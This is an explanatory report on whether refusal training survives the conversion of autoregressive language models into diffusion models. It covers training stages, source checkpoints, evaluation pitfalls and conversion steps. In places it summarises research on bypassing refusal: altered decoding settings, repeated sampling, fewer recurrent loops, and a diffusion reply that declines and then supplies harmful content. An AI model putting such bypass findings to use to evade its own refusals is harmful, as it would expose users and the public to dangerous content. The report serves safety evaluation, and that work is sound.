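# Whether safety alignment survives converting autoregressive language models into diffusion language models

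## What conversion changes and what it means for safety to survive it

A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write from left to right and predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model starts from a reply made of blanks or random tokens and fills it in over several steps, often many tokens at a time. Training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so many developers convert an existing autoregressive model by retraining it to fill in blanks. The original model has often had safety training, which teaches it to decline requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Conversion changes both the weights that safety training adjusted and the way the model writes, so the converted model may not still decline these requests.

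### One sentence, written two ways

Suppose a user asks where the kettle is, and the answer is "The kettle is on the stove." An autoregressive model takes the question as input, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first, and picks "The". It then takes the question plus "The" as input and picks "kettle", and continues this way, with one pass through the network for each word. "Stove" can't influence the choice of "kettle" because it hasn't been generated yet. The network's attention, which lets one position use information from others, covers only earlier positions.

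A diffusion language model generating "The kettle is on the stove" begins with six blanks. In a single pass, it predicts a word for every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and blanks out the rest. That might leave "___ kettle ___ ___ ___ stove". Attention runs in both directions, so the next pass can use words on both sides of a blank, and "The", "is", "on" and "the" are now easy to predict. The sentence takes two passes, whereas generating one word per pass would take six. Each pass is a denoising step, and the rule that decides which words to keep, and how many, is the sampler.

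Filling several blanks at once is faster, but the model picks words in the same step independently of each other, so two neighboring blanks can both come out as "the". The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), on a converted model from Google DeepMind, lists this kind of stuttering as a rare fault and attributes it to the small number of steps. Unlike the model in the kettle example, DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so it can revise any word until the passage is finished. It also generates blocks of 256 tokens one after another, from left to right, a hybrid known as block diffusion.

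### Where a chat model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. This produces a base checkpoint, which continues whatever text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts paired with desired responses. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or simpler methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO).

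Models learn to refuse mostly in the later stages of training. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as teaching a model to answer malicious requests with standardized refusals. Consistent with this, *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base versions of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, complied with most harmful requests, while the instruction-tuned versions complied with fewer than 2%. Pretraining also matters for safety. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google screened the input data for the model behind DiffusionGemma and added further safety measures during training. But screening data mainly limits what a model knows rather than teaching it to refuse.

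So it matters where in this sequence the conversion happens. DiffusionGemma starts from the final, safety-trained weights of Gemma 4, so conversion could remove refusal behavior the model already has. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted base checkpoints and did supervised fine-tuning and DPO afterward, so any refusal behavior in their finished models did not have to survive conversion.

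### Why developers convert instead of starting over

The most obvious reason is money. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) compares the training budgets of several diffusion models of similar size, pricing them all at the same rental rates. All of the dollar figures and some of the GPU-hours are the paper's own estimates.

| Model | Starts from | Diffusion training data | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
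|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA 8B | Nothing | 12 trillion tokens | 404,449 | $2,099,494 |
| LLaDA 8B | Nothing | 2.3 trillion tokens | 130,000 | $674,830 |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 | 580 billion tokens | 17,105 | $88,791 |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | LLaMA | 65 billion tokens | 1,917 | $9,951 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Qwen2.5 | About 1 billion tokens | 768 | $3,987 |
| BYOD | Four instruction-tuned models | At most 102 million tokens | 3.2 | $11 |

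The figures for conversion are this low partly because they leave out the training of the original autoregressive model, which someone else has already done. The BYOD models, which are among those with the lowest figures, also write noticeably less fluent text than the models they were converted from.

Conversion also reuses knowledge. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dream 7B* that Dream beat LLaDA on general, mathematical and coding tasks with about a quarter of the training data, and they expect stronger autoregressive models to yield stronger diffusion models. Bie and colleagues used conversion to build a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, and they point out that those trained from scratch have mostly stayed at 8 billion or fewer.

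That explains why people who want a diffusion model get one by conversion. They want one mainly for its speed. DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 204 for Gemma 4 in its ordinary mode, though the advantage shrinks as a server handles more users at once. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) also lists finer control over the length and format of a reply as an advantage.

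*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) reports that existing conversion methods mainly adapt the training objective, the attention pattern, the masking convention or the sampling procedure. Methods also differ widely in how much they change the weights. Kuiper and Bagheri leave every original weight unchanged and train an add-on that makes up 4 to 6% of the final model. DiffusionGemma's developers retrained the model itself, but the result still fits the original architecture and can write from left to right with a modest loss of quality.

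### Three strengths of survival

"Safety survived" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Behavioral survival* means that the converted model refuses plainly worded harmful requests as often as its source checkpoint, the exact set of weights from which the conversion started, without refusing more harmless requests. Without the second condition, a model that refuses everything would pass. The comparison has to be with the source. Google's public model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, reports minimal policy violations and large safety gains over Gemma 3, an older generation. It gives no safety figures comparing DiffusionGemma with the Gemma 4 weights it came from, so whether the converted model is more or less safe than its source remains open.

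*Robust survival* means that attempts to bypass refusal, such as disguising the request, changing the decoding settings or repeating the request many times, succeed no more often on the converted model than on the source.

*Mechanistic survival* means that the same internal parts still produce the model's safe behavior after conversion. Candidates include safety neurons and a refusal direction. Safety neurons are a small set of units whose activity separates harmful from harmless prompts. A refusal direction is a direction in the model's internal activations that also separates these prompts and influences whether the model refuses.

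A converted model can show behavioral survival without robust survival, because testing one answer per request can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Few requests led to harmful output when a model answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 6 to 60 times as many requests led to harmful output at least once, depending on the model, and the models' safety ranking could change. A converted model could therefore match its source on a standard test and still fail far more often over thousands of conversations.

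The mechanism can also survive while the behavior disappears. The clearest demonstration comes from recurrent-depth models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that cutting the number of loops removed much of the refusal without any change to the weights. Information about harm was still present in the shortened model. In one checkpoint, adding the refusal direction back by hand raised refusal of harmful prompts from 32% to 91%, but in two others the same edit raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts about equally. Cutting loops is only an analogy for conversion, but it shows that changing how a model runs can be enough to lose a behavior that its weights still support.

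A model can also refuse without a trained refusal mechanism. The base version of LLaDA had no safety training, but when Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal phrase near the start of its reply before denoising began, it mostly went on to produce safe text. The model kept the rest of its reply consistent with the refusal it was given.

Someone deciding only whether a model is safe to deploy might not care about the mechanism behind its behavior, but someone who wants to repair it should. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, for a different kind of evaluation, that when refusal drops, the model may have stopped recognizing harm, or it may still recognize harm but fail to act on it. Refusal rates don't distinguish these cases. Lost recognition calls for more or better safety data, but if only the link from recognition to refusal has failed, that link needs repair.

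### Refusal, harmlessness and nonsense

A reply is a refusal if it declines the request, and it is harmless if it contains nothing harmful. The two usually go together, but a reply can decline and still contain harmful content, or comply without containing any. Measuring only whichever is easier can therefore miss these cases.

A model can comply with a dangerous request harmlessly, for example by offering generalities too vague to help anyone. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore reports refusal separately from harm, to distinguish safety through refusal from safety through harmless answers. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, counting every non-refusal as a harmful answer overstated the harm by a factor of 2 to 3 in one test and 6 to 16 in another.

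A reply can also contain an apology and still be harmful. Wang and colleagues show one reply from a diffusion model, produced under an intervention meant to break the model's safety, that opens by declining and later supplies the harmful content. A program that checked only the opening would count it as a refusal.

Programs of that kind also miss real refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), LLaDA responded to a set of unsafe prompts under one decoding method. A search for stock refusal openings counted 53.5% of the replies as refusals, while a judge model counted 97.5%. Missed refusals are a particular risk in before-and-after comparisons, because a converted model may just phrase its refusals differently. Judge models also make mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that one commercial moderation tool wrongly marked 34 replies from a Llama model as harmful, 32 of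 which were refusals by their wording.

Most papers report the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and call it the attack success rate even when there is no attack. "Harmful-response rate" is a better name. This rate measures harmlessness but does not directly measure refusal.

Incoherent output can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the judge. A reply that repeats one word 200 times is harmless only because it is meaningless, yet some scoring rules count it as safe. The instructions to the judge in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), for example, put nonsensical text in the same class as refusals. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), by contrast, the safety classifier Llama-Guard marked 73% of degenerate replies as unsafe, though they contained nothing harmful. For one fine-tuned model, discarding such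 replies lowered the harmful-response rate from 19% to 0.5%.

This is a practical worry for converted models, especially those converted with little retraining. In *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) retrained a 30-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. When they used the usual approach of retraining the model in place, it kept most of its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions but lost nearly all of its ability to write working programs. The damage was worse on tasks that required longer outputs. If the same pattern held for safety tests, a badly converted model could still produce refusals, which are short, but not useful instructions for doing harm, which are usually long. It would then look well aligned only because it could no longer write long, coherent answers. A fair test therefore has to check that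 the model can still write a coherent long answer to a harmless request.

### Why refusal might carry over, and why it might not

Safety alignment might survive conversion because the converted model starts from the source model's weights, and conversion is meant to preserve what the source model learned, including refusal. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that diffusion models converted from Qwen2.5 inherit its safety neurons, as one would expect if retraining mostly builds on the existing network. Generating text by denoising might even improve safety. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed that later denoising steps sometimes replace unsafe fragments from earlier ones with a refusal.

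Conversion could also weaken safety alignment, because retraining overwrites the original model's weights. Bie and colleagues warn that switching abruptly to the new objective can severely degrade what a model learned in pretraining, and there is no obvious reason why refusal would not degrade too.

The more specific worry concerns the order in which a model writes its reply. Several researchers think that safety training is shallow, and *A2D* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that simple refusal training typically affects only the first few tokens of a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this by the tendency of an autoregressive model to stay consistent with what it has already written. Training can therefore produce a full refusal by shifting just the first few words toward one. This works only if the model writes those words first. A diffusion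 model may fill in the middle of a reply before the beginning, so when it gets to where "I'm sorry" belongs, the surrounding text may already point toward an answer.

Wang and colleagues found that typical refusal words in LLaDA and Dream appeared within the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the reply, so the feared reordering is not the normal case in practice. However, this is not evidence that safety alignment was inherited from an autoregressive model.

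LLaDA shows the same pattern, although it was not converted from an autoregressive model. The pattern therefore more likely comes from the fine-tuning data, in which refusals tend to open with the same few words.

The disagreement is largely about when a model's refusal is determined. If this happens while the model processes the request, the order in which it then generates the reply should matter little. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) offers some support for this. Its method computes a refusal score from an autoregressive model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any of the reply, and the same state also distinguishes ten categories of harm with good accuracy. But the experiments with fewer loops showed that information can be present without having any effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also reports that models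 encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that the two were nearly unrelated directions in one model, so a conversion could damage one while preserving the other.

Converted models also differ in how they process the prompt. DiffusionGemma processes it from left to right, as Gemma 4 does, and uses two-way attention only for the block it is generating. In the BYOD models, every position in the prompt can also attend to the unfinished reply. If refusal depends on how the model processes the prompt, it should be more likely to survive conversion in DiffusionGemma than in the BYOD models, even though BYOD leaves all the original weights in place.

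## Finding out which checkpoint a diffusion model was converted from

A converted model can only inherit safety training that its source checkpoint had. Suppose a diffusion model declines to explain how to forge a prescription. If its source also declined that request, the refusal may have come through the conversion. If the source was a base checkpoint with no safety training, the refusal probably came from the developers' instruction training after the conversion. Both histories could produce the same reply, so testing the finished model can't distinguish them. The first step is therefore to look up which checkpoint the weights came from.

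Developers can convert a base checkpoint and then train the result to follow instructions (convert-then-tune), or they can convert a model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests (tune-then-convert).

Dream 7B and DiffuLLaMA are two of the best-known converted models. DiffuLLaMA was not converted from a safety-trained chat model, and Dream almost certainly wasn't either.

### Why the name of the source is not enough

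"Converted from Qwen2.5" is ambiguous because the 7B model comes in a base version, Qwen2.5-7B, and an instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes these models, lists pretraining as the only training stage of Qwen2.5-7B and recommends against using base models for conversation.

Qwen3 seems to use the opposite naming convention from Qwen2.5. In *dLLM*, a toolkit for building diffusion language models, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) convert a model they call Qwen3-0.6B and compare the results with one they call Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The "Base" suffix suggests that the plain name refers to the instruction-tuned version. A reader who applied the Qwen2.5 convention would then mistake an instruction-tuned source for a base model.

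The term "base model" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a model with pretraining only or whatever model a developer started from. The model card for Efficient-Large-Model's *Fast-dLLM v2 (7B)* uses the second sense and lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) describes Fast-dLLM v2 7B as coming from the same base model as Dream, but also notes that Fast-dLLM v2 started from the instruction-tuned version. The difference may matter little in that paper, which is about running models at lower numerical precision, but for a study of safety it matters more than anything else about the source.

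The word "pretrained" is no more reliable a guide to the starting checkpoint. *Fast-dLLM v2* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refers only to adapting pretrained autoregressive models in its abstract, but specifies Qwen2.5-Instruct in its description of the method.

### DiffuLLaMA had no safety training to inherit

Meta released LLaMA 2 7B as a base model and a chat model, and the chat model has "chat" in its name. Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, list "LLAMA-2-7-HF", the base model, as the source of DiffuLLaMA. They continued its pretraining on a mixture of 70% SlimPajama, a general text collection, and 30% Starcoder, a collection of code.

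Gong and colleagues left instruction tuning for future work, although their abstract lists following instructions among the converted models' abilities. DiffuLLaMA's accuracy on a set of SAT math problems fell from 23.6% to 9.5% when it was shown examples with worked solutions, which often help instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the lack of instruction tuning explains this drop.

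DiffuLLaMA's developers converted a base checkpoint and never tuned the result, so the model had no safety training before or after conversion. If it answers a harmful request, that is no evidence that conversion destroys refusal, and a refusal would be odd but wouldn't show that safety training had survived.

### Which Qwen2.5 Dream came from

Dream takes more detective work. Ye and colleagues write that they initialized it from "Qwen2.5 weights" and gave it the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't say outright which version they used. Several things point to the base version:

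- Under Qwen's naming rule, Qwen2.5-7B without a suffix is the base model.
- Ye and colleagues describe the first stage of Dream's training as pretraining, and they compare the result with other base models, including Qwen2.5 7B.
- The same group later built Dream-Coder 7B, a diffusion model for programming. HKU NLP, the group's site at the University of Hong Kong, gives its source explicitly as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B base.
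- *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* specifies the instruction-tuned version for Fast-dLLM v2 as if it were a departure from Dream's source.

All of this is weaker evidence than a plain statement from the developers. The Dream-Coder evidence is suggestive because it shows what the group did when it repeated the method, but a group can change its practice between models. Still, all of the evidence supports the same conclusion, and Dream's documentation contains no sign of the instruction-tuned version.

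### Where Dream's refusals came from

Finding out where Dream-Instruct learned to refuse doesn't depend entirely on knowing which checkpoint it was converted from. Dream-Base, the model between Qwen2.5 and Dream-Instruct, has been through the conversion but not the new instruction training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Dream-Base mostly complied with harmful requests and Dream-Instruct rarely did, so the refusing behavior appeared after the conversion.

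The conversion used 580 billion tokens of openly available text. Ye and colleagues took general text from Dolma, code from OpenCoder, and more text and mathematics from DCLM-Baseline. These are pretraining collections, and nothing in the account of this stage suggests that it was meant to teach refusal. HKU NLP mentions several preprocessing and curation steps but no safety training.

Ye and colleagues then did supervised fine-tuning of Dream-Base for three epochs on 1.8 million instruction-response pairs, which they selected from two public sources, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2. They call this stage "lightweight" and an early exploration, and they did no preference training or reinforcement learning afterward. This fine-tuning is the only documented training that separates Dream-Base from Dream-Instruct, so it is the likely origin of Dream-Instruct's refusals.

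LLaDA, which was not converted from an autoregressive model, supports this explanation. Its instruction training was also supervised fine-tuning alone, on 4.5 million pairs, and Wang and colleagues found the same change between its base and instruction-tuned versions. Fine-tuning can evidently produce a refusal rate like Dream-Instruct's in a model with no autoregressive source.

Ye and colleagues don't report how many of Dream's 1.8 million pairs are refusals, or whether their selection kept or dropped any safety examples in the two sources. The size of the change in behavior suggests that at least some refusals were left in, but this is indirect evidence, and a count of the refusals in the selected pairs would be much better. It would also help to know what kinds of harmful request the refusals cover, since a model might learn to decline the kinds it saw in training and still answer others.

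If Dream did start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then conversion removed most of the source's refusal behavior and fine-tuning restored it, so Dream would be an example of safety behavior failing to survive conversion. The fine-tuning might also have reactivated an old refusal mechanism rather than built a new one, which would matter to anyone studying the model's internals. Whichever checkpoint Dream started from, Dream-Instruct's low harmful-response rate would not show that refusal had survived conversion.

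### LLaDA2.0 and a similar model from Tencent

The source checkpoints for LLaDA2.0 are easier to identify because Bie and colleagues call them base models. The team converted Ling-mini-2.0 into a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model and Ling-flash-2.0 into a 100-billion-parameter one.

Bie and colleagues' later instruction training might have taught refusal, but their paper gives little detail. They say that they optimized the released models for safety as well as for following instructions. They sort their fine-tuning data into reasoning tasks, general tasks such as creative writing and dialogue, and industrial tasks that imitate professional workflows, with no separate category for safety. None of their 47 benchmarks tests safety, including those in the group labeled "Agent & Alignment", which covers calling software tools and following instructions. The general data or the later preference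 data could include safety examples, but the paper gives no way to tell how many there were or how well they worked.

Anyone running the missing safety test could also choose the wrong checkpoint for comparison. Bie and colleagues use the name Ling-mini-2.0 both for the base model they converted and for a comparison model in their results. The comparison model scores 47.66% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. That would be surprising for a model with only pretraining, so this version probably had its own instruction training. If so, it is not the model that was converted into LLaDA2.0-mini. The two were trained separately from the same base checkpoint, and a difference in refusal between them could come from that separate training as easily as from the diffusion method.

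Tencent's *WeDLM-7B* also appears to be a conversion of a base checkpoint. Its model card lists Qwen2.5-7B as the source, describes the converted model as a base version, and points to a separate instruction-tuned version. The card doesn't explain how Tencent made that version, so the order of conversion and instruction tuning is less certain than for Dream or LLaDA2.0.

### Models that were already instruction-tuned

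Fast-dLLM v2 is the clearest example of tune-then-convert. Wu and colleagues started from the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the Efficient-Large-Model model card confirms this for the 7B version. They trained the smaller model on about 3.15 billion tokens and the larger on about 1.31 billion. Dream was trained on 580 billion, so Fast-dLLM v2's weights had less opportunity to move away from those of the source model.

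The type of data also differs. Dream's conversion used ordinary documents, whereas Wu and colleagues used prompts with responses, from a subset of Nvidia's LLaMA-Nemotron post-training dataset. They describe the subset as high-quality instruction-following examples from a broad range of domains but don't list them, so it is unclear whether the model saw refusals during conversion. If it did, the conversion could have refreshed the source model's safety training while changing how the model generates text. If it didn't, the model was trained only on compliant responses, and some loss of refusal might come from the data rather than from diffusion.

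A good way to separate these effects is to train the source model on the same data without converting it. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5, using ordinary next-token prediction for the same number of steps. The table shows two of their results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Original Qwen2.5 | Same data, next-token training | Fast-dLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.4 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
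| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 70.8 | 69.5 | 61.4 |

The middle column shows that the new data produced nearly all of the gain in school mathematics between the first and last columns, so little of it came from diffusion. Next-token training on the same data barely changed the score on IFEval, so most of the drop on that benchmark came with the conversion. The smaller model's diffusion version, however, scored higher on IFEval than both the original and the model with next-token training.

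The same comparison would work for refusal. If the model kept refusing after next-token training but the diffusion version did not, the conversion would be the likely cause. If both lost refusal equally, the cause would be the data. But Wu and colleagues tested these models only on capability, not on refusal or harmful responses.

The small models from the dLLM toolkit probably belong here too. Zhou and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone to convert Qwen3-0.6B into two diffusion models, one that fills in a whole reply and one that uses block diffusion. The source was probably the instruction-tuned version, as the naming suggests, though the paper doesn't state this directly.

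Even when the source checkpoint is correctly identified, these models are a poor test of whether safety alignment survives conversion. Zhou and colleagues made ten passes over training data that included Tulu 3, one of the two datasets used to train Dream-Instruct. The data also included SmolTalk, from the developers of SmolLM 2, and a set of coding examples. If this sort of data taught Dream to refuse, it could have taught these models too. A refusal from one of them might be left over from Qwen3 or learned during the conversion.

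DiffusionGemma and the BYOD models are also cases of tune-then-convert. The table below sorts the models and gives the evidence for each source.

| Model | Source checkpoint | Order | Evidence for the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, base | Converted, never tuned | Checkpoint name given by Gong and colleagues |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, almost certainly base | Convert-then-tune | Naming, comparisons and a sibling model |
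| LLaDA2.0 | Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0, base | Convert-then-tune | Stated by Bie and colleagues |
| WeDLM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Probably convert-then-tune | Tencent's card and Qwen's naming rule |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, instruction-tuned | Tune-then-convert | Stated in the paper, with the card confirming the 7B source |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4, instruction-tuned | Tune-then-convert | Google DeepMind's technical report |
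| dLLM toolkit models | Qwen3 0.6B, probably instruction-tuned | Tune-then-convert | Naming used by Zhou and colleagues |
| BYOD models | Four instruction-tuned models | Tune-then-convert | Stated by Kuiper and Bagheri |

### What each order can test

Convert-then-tune models can show whether a diffusion model can learn to refuse. This matters because a developer who can teach refusal after conversion may not need it to survive conversion. A fair test would compare Dream with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B after next-token training on the same 1.8 million pairs. Both models would then have learned refusal from the same examples, so the remaining difference would come from the conversion and the way each model generates text.

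The more obvious comparison, between Dream-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mixes several differences together. According to Ye and colleagues, the Qwen model was trained on about a million fine-tuning pairs and another 150,000 for reinforcement learning, a stage Dream didn't have. If Qwen were safer, its additional training might be the whole explanation. Comparing Dream-Instruct with Fast-dLLM v2 has a similar problem. Both descend from the Qwen2.5 7B family, but Dream-Instruct had to learn refusal after conversion, while Fast-dLLM v2 already had it. A difference in refusal caused by this might be mistaken for an effect of how each model generates text.

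A base checkpoint can still pass on something relevant to safety. Pretraining may teach a model to tell dangerous topics from ordinary ones before it is trained to refuse, and the pretraining text may even include refusals copied from other chatbots. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that models converted from Qwen2.5 inherit its safety neurons, but what this shows depends on the source checkpoint. If that was the base version, shared neurons would be evidence that features from pretraining survived. They could be evidence that safety training survived only if the source had been through it.

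Testing whether safety alignment survives conversion requires a source checkpoint that already refused harmful requests, so Fast-dLLM v2 and DiffusionGemma are better candidates than Dream or LLaDA2.0. The converted model also has to be tested before it gets any further safety training. Even then, a change in refusal shows only the combined effect of the new data and the switch to diffusion, unless someone also trains the source on the same data with next-token prediction for comparison.

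## Following the conversion to see where refusal could be lost

Conversion changes what a model learns to predict, which words can influence each other and the order in which the model can choose them. Any of these changes could weaken refusal. Researchers have measured how several of them affect performance in mathematics, programming and knowledge, and how much they change the weights. They have not measured refusal after each step, so most claims about how a given step affects it are conjecture. The nearest direct evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning of autoregressive models.

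### From predicting the next word to filling in blanks

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. An autoregressive model's loss on a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Here $x_n$ is the token at position $n$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token given the tokens before it. With the natural logarithm, a correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

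To train a diffusion model, developers draw a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and blank out each token with probability $t$. In the notation above, the loss that Gong and colleagues used for DiffuLLaMA is

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{t} \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n \log p_\theta(x_n \mid \tilde{x})$$

The symbol $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its blanks, and $m_n$ is 1 if token $n$ is blank and 0 if it is visible. Only the blanks count toward the loss. Since a fraction $t$ of the tokens is blank on average, the weight $1/t$ makes up for leaving out the visible ones.

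Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription and the training reply is "I can't help with that." The reply has six tokens if "can't" and the period count as one each. If $t$ is 0.5, training might blank out "can't", "with" and "that". The probabilities below are invented and are the same for both models to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | I | can't | help | with | that | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
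| Probability of the correct token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Next-token loss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Masked loss before weighting | visible | 0.69 | visible | 0.11 | 0.22 | visible |

The next-token losses add up to 2.04. The masked losses add up to 1.02, which the weight of 2 raises to 2.04. The totals match exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the weight generally keeps the two losses on a similar scale.

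The autoregressive model predicts "can't" from the request and "I", but the diffusion model is given "I ___ help ___ ___." and has to predict "can't" with "help" already in place, where "can" would fit just as well. If $t$ is 1/6 and "can't" is the only blank, the weight is 6 and this word adds 4.16 to the loss. The source model was never trained to choose between "can" and "can't" with the rest of the sentence already written.

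Neither formula has a term for refusal. Both reward the model for predicting whatever text the developers supply. If that text includes refusals, the model practices refusing as a diffusion model. Otherwise, refusal survives only to the extent that training on other text leaves it intact.

Some developers keep the next-token loss when they add the diffusion loss. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, trained on the next-token loss plus 0.3 times the diffusion loss. In a test on 25 billion tokens, including the next-token loss raised the average score on code and mathematics from 62.8 to 70.3, the largest gain from any of their techniques. It might also protect refusal, but it can reinforce refusals only if the training data contains them.

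The same researchers also fine-tuned one model with the diffusion loss and one without it, on the same number of tokens, and had both generate text from left to right. Average accuracy barely changed, but the score on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, fell from 71.7 to 68.7, a difference on one benchmark that could be noise. The larger Fast-dLLM v2 model also scored lower on IFEval than its next-token control, but the gap was slightly larger on MATH, a harder mathematics test than GSM8K (61.6 against 72.0). These results don't show that behavior learned in instruction tuning is easier to disturb than mathematical ability.

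### Letting every position read in both directions

Autoregressive models use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the model's internal state at "kill" therefore can't reflect the words "Python process", but with two-way attention it can. If the prompt positions can also attend to the reply, their internal states change again at every denoising step as the blanks fill in.

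Safety training taught the source model to refuse based on hidden states computed with causal attention. When those states change, the model might miss some harmful requests, or it might get better at recognizing harmless ones that only look dangerous, though both possibilities are conjecture.

Gong and colleagues devised attention mask annealing to make this change gradually. At each training step, they sample how much of the text to its right a position may read, and increase this amount until all of it is visible. They used 10,000 annealing steps to convert GPT-2, a small older model, into DiffuGPT. In a preliminary test on school mathematics, omitting annealing lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 43.3% for the smaller version of GPT-2 and from 49.7% to 47.2% for the larger. They considered this effect minimal and skipped annealing for DiffuLLaMA, which switched to two-way attention at once.

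*From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025), a paper from Peking University and Huawei, argues that annealing can mislead the model because early tokens see a random part of the text to come. The paper recommends block diffusion instead, with two-way attention only inside the block the model is currently writing.

The best evidence that the attention pattern matters comes from Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient-DLM*. They converted Qwen2.5 1.5B in several ways, training most versions on 50 billion tokens. The original model averaged 41.8% on six tests of code and mathematics. A version with two-way attention over the whole text scored 19.3%, and one with two-way attention only within blocks scored 38.4%. The weights also changed more in the whole-text version than in the block version, both in the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers, where researchers look for safety neurons.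 We can only guess whether this larger change affects those neurons.

Part of the damage seems to come from changing how the model reads finished text rather than how it fills in blanks. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* compares two block diffusion models after 2,000 training iterations. One kept causal attention for the prompt and completed blocks, while the other also used two-way attention within those blocks. The causal model scored higher on both HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (41.5 against 24.4), and school mathematics (68.8 against 60.1).

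Lu and colleagues got a related result using two copies of the source model, one to read the context and one to fill in blanks. When they trained both copies instead of freezing the reading copy, the model scored 40.8 instead of 54.2 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but almost the same on programming. Training both copies doubled the number of weights being adjusted, which may explain some of the difference. But if refusal depends on how a model reads the request, these two experiments show a step where it could be lost even though the model still writes well.

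Conversion can also leave a model's attention unchanged. In *From AR to Diffusion*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept causal attention everywhere, so their model, FLUID, fills each blank using only the text to its left. Two-way attention therefore could not cause any loss of refusal in FLUID. They also trained FLUID on replies written by its source model, which would include refusals if the source declined any of the training prompts. If FLUID refused as often as its source, the training data might explain this as much as the attention pattern does.

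### Keeping each prediction one position ahead

An autoregressive model's output at one position is its prediction for the next position. In "I can't help", the internal state at "I" predicts "can't". Diffusion models usually predict a blank from the blank's own position, so if a converted model used this convention, all of its old outputs would be off by one position.

Gong and colleagues avoid this with the shift operation. The state at position $i$ still predicts token $i+1$, as in the autoregressive model, even when that token is a blank in the middle of a sentence. Ye and colleagues adopted the shift for Dream, and Wu and colleagues for Fast-dLLM v2.

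Researchers have found conflicting results on whether the shift helps. In the GPT-2 experiments, removing it lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 33.5% for the smaller model and from 49.7% to 34.5% for the larger, much more than removing annealing did. In *Efficient-DLM*, Fu and colleagues found that removing it slightly raised the average score, from 37.7% to 38.4% with block-wise attention. Training length may explain the difference. The GPT-2 models were fine-tuned on a single set of mathematics problems, whereas the 50 billion tokens used in *Efficient-DLM* may be enough for a model to learn to predict without the shift.

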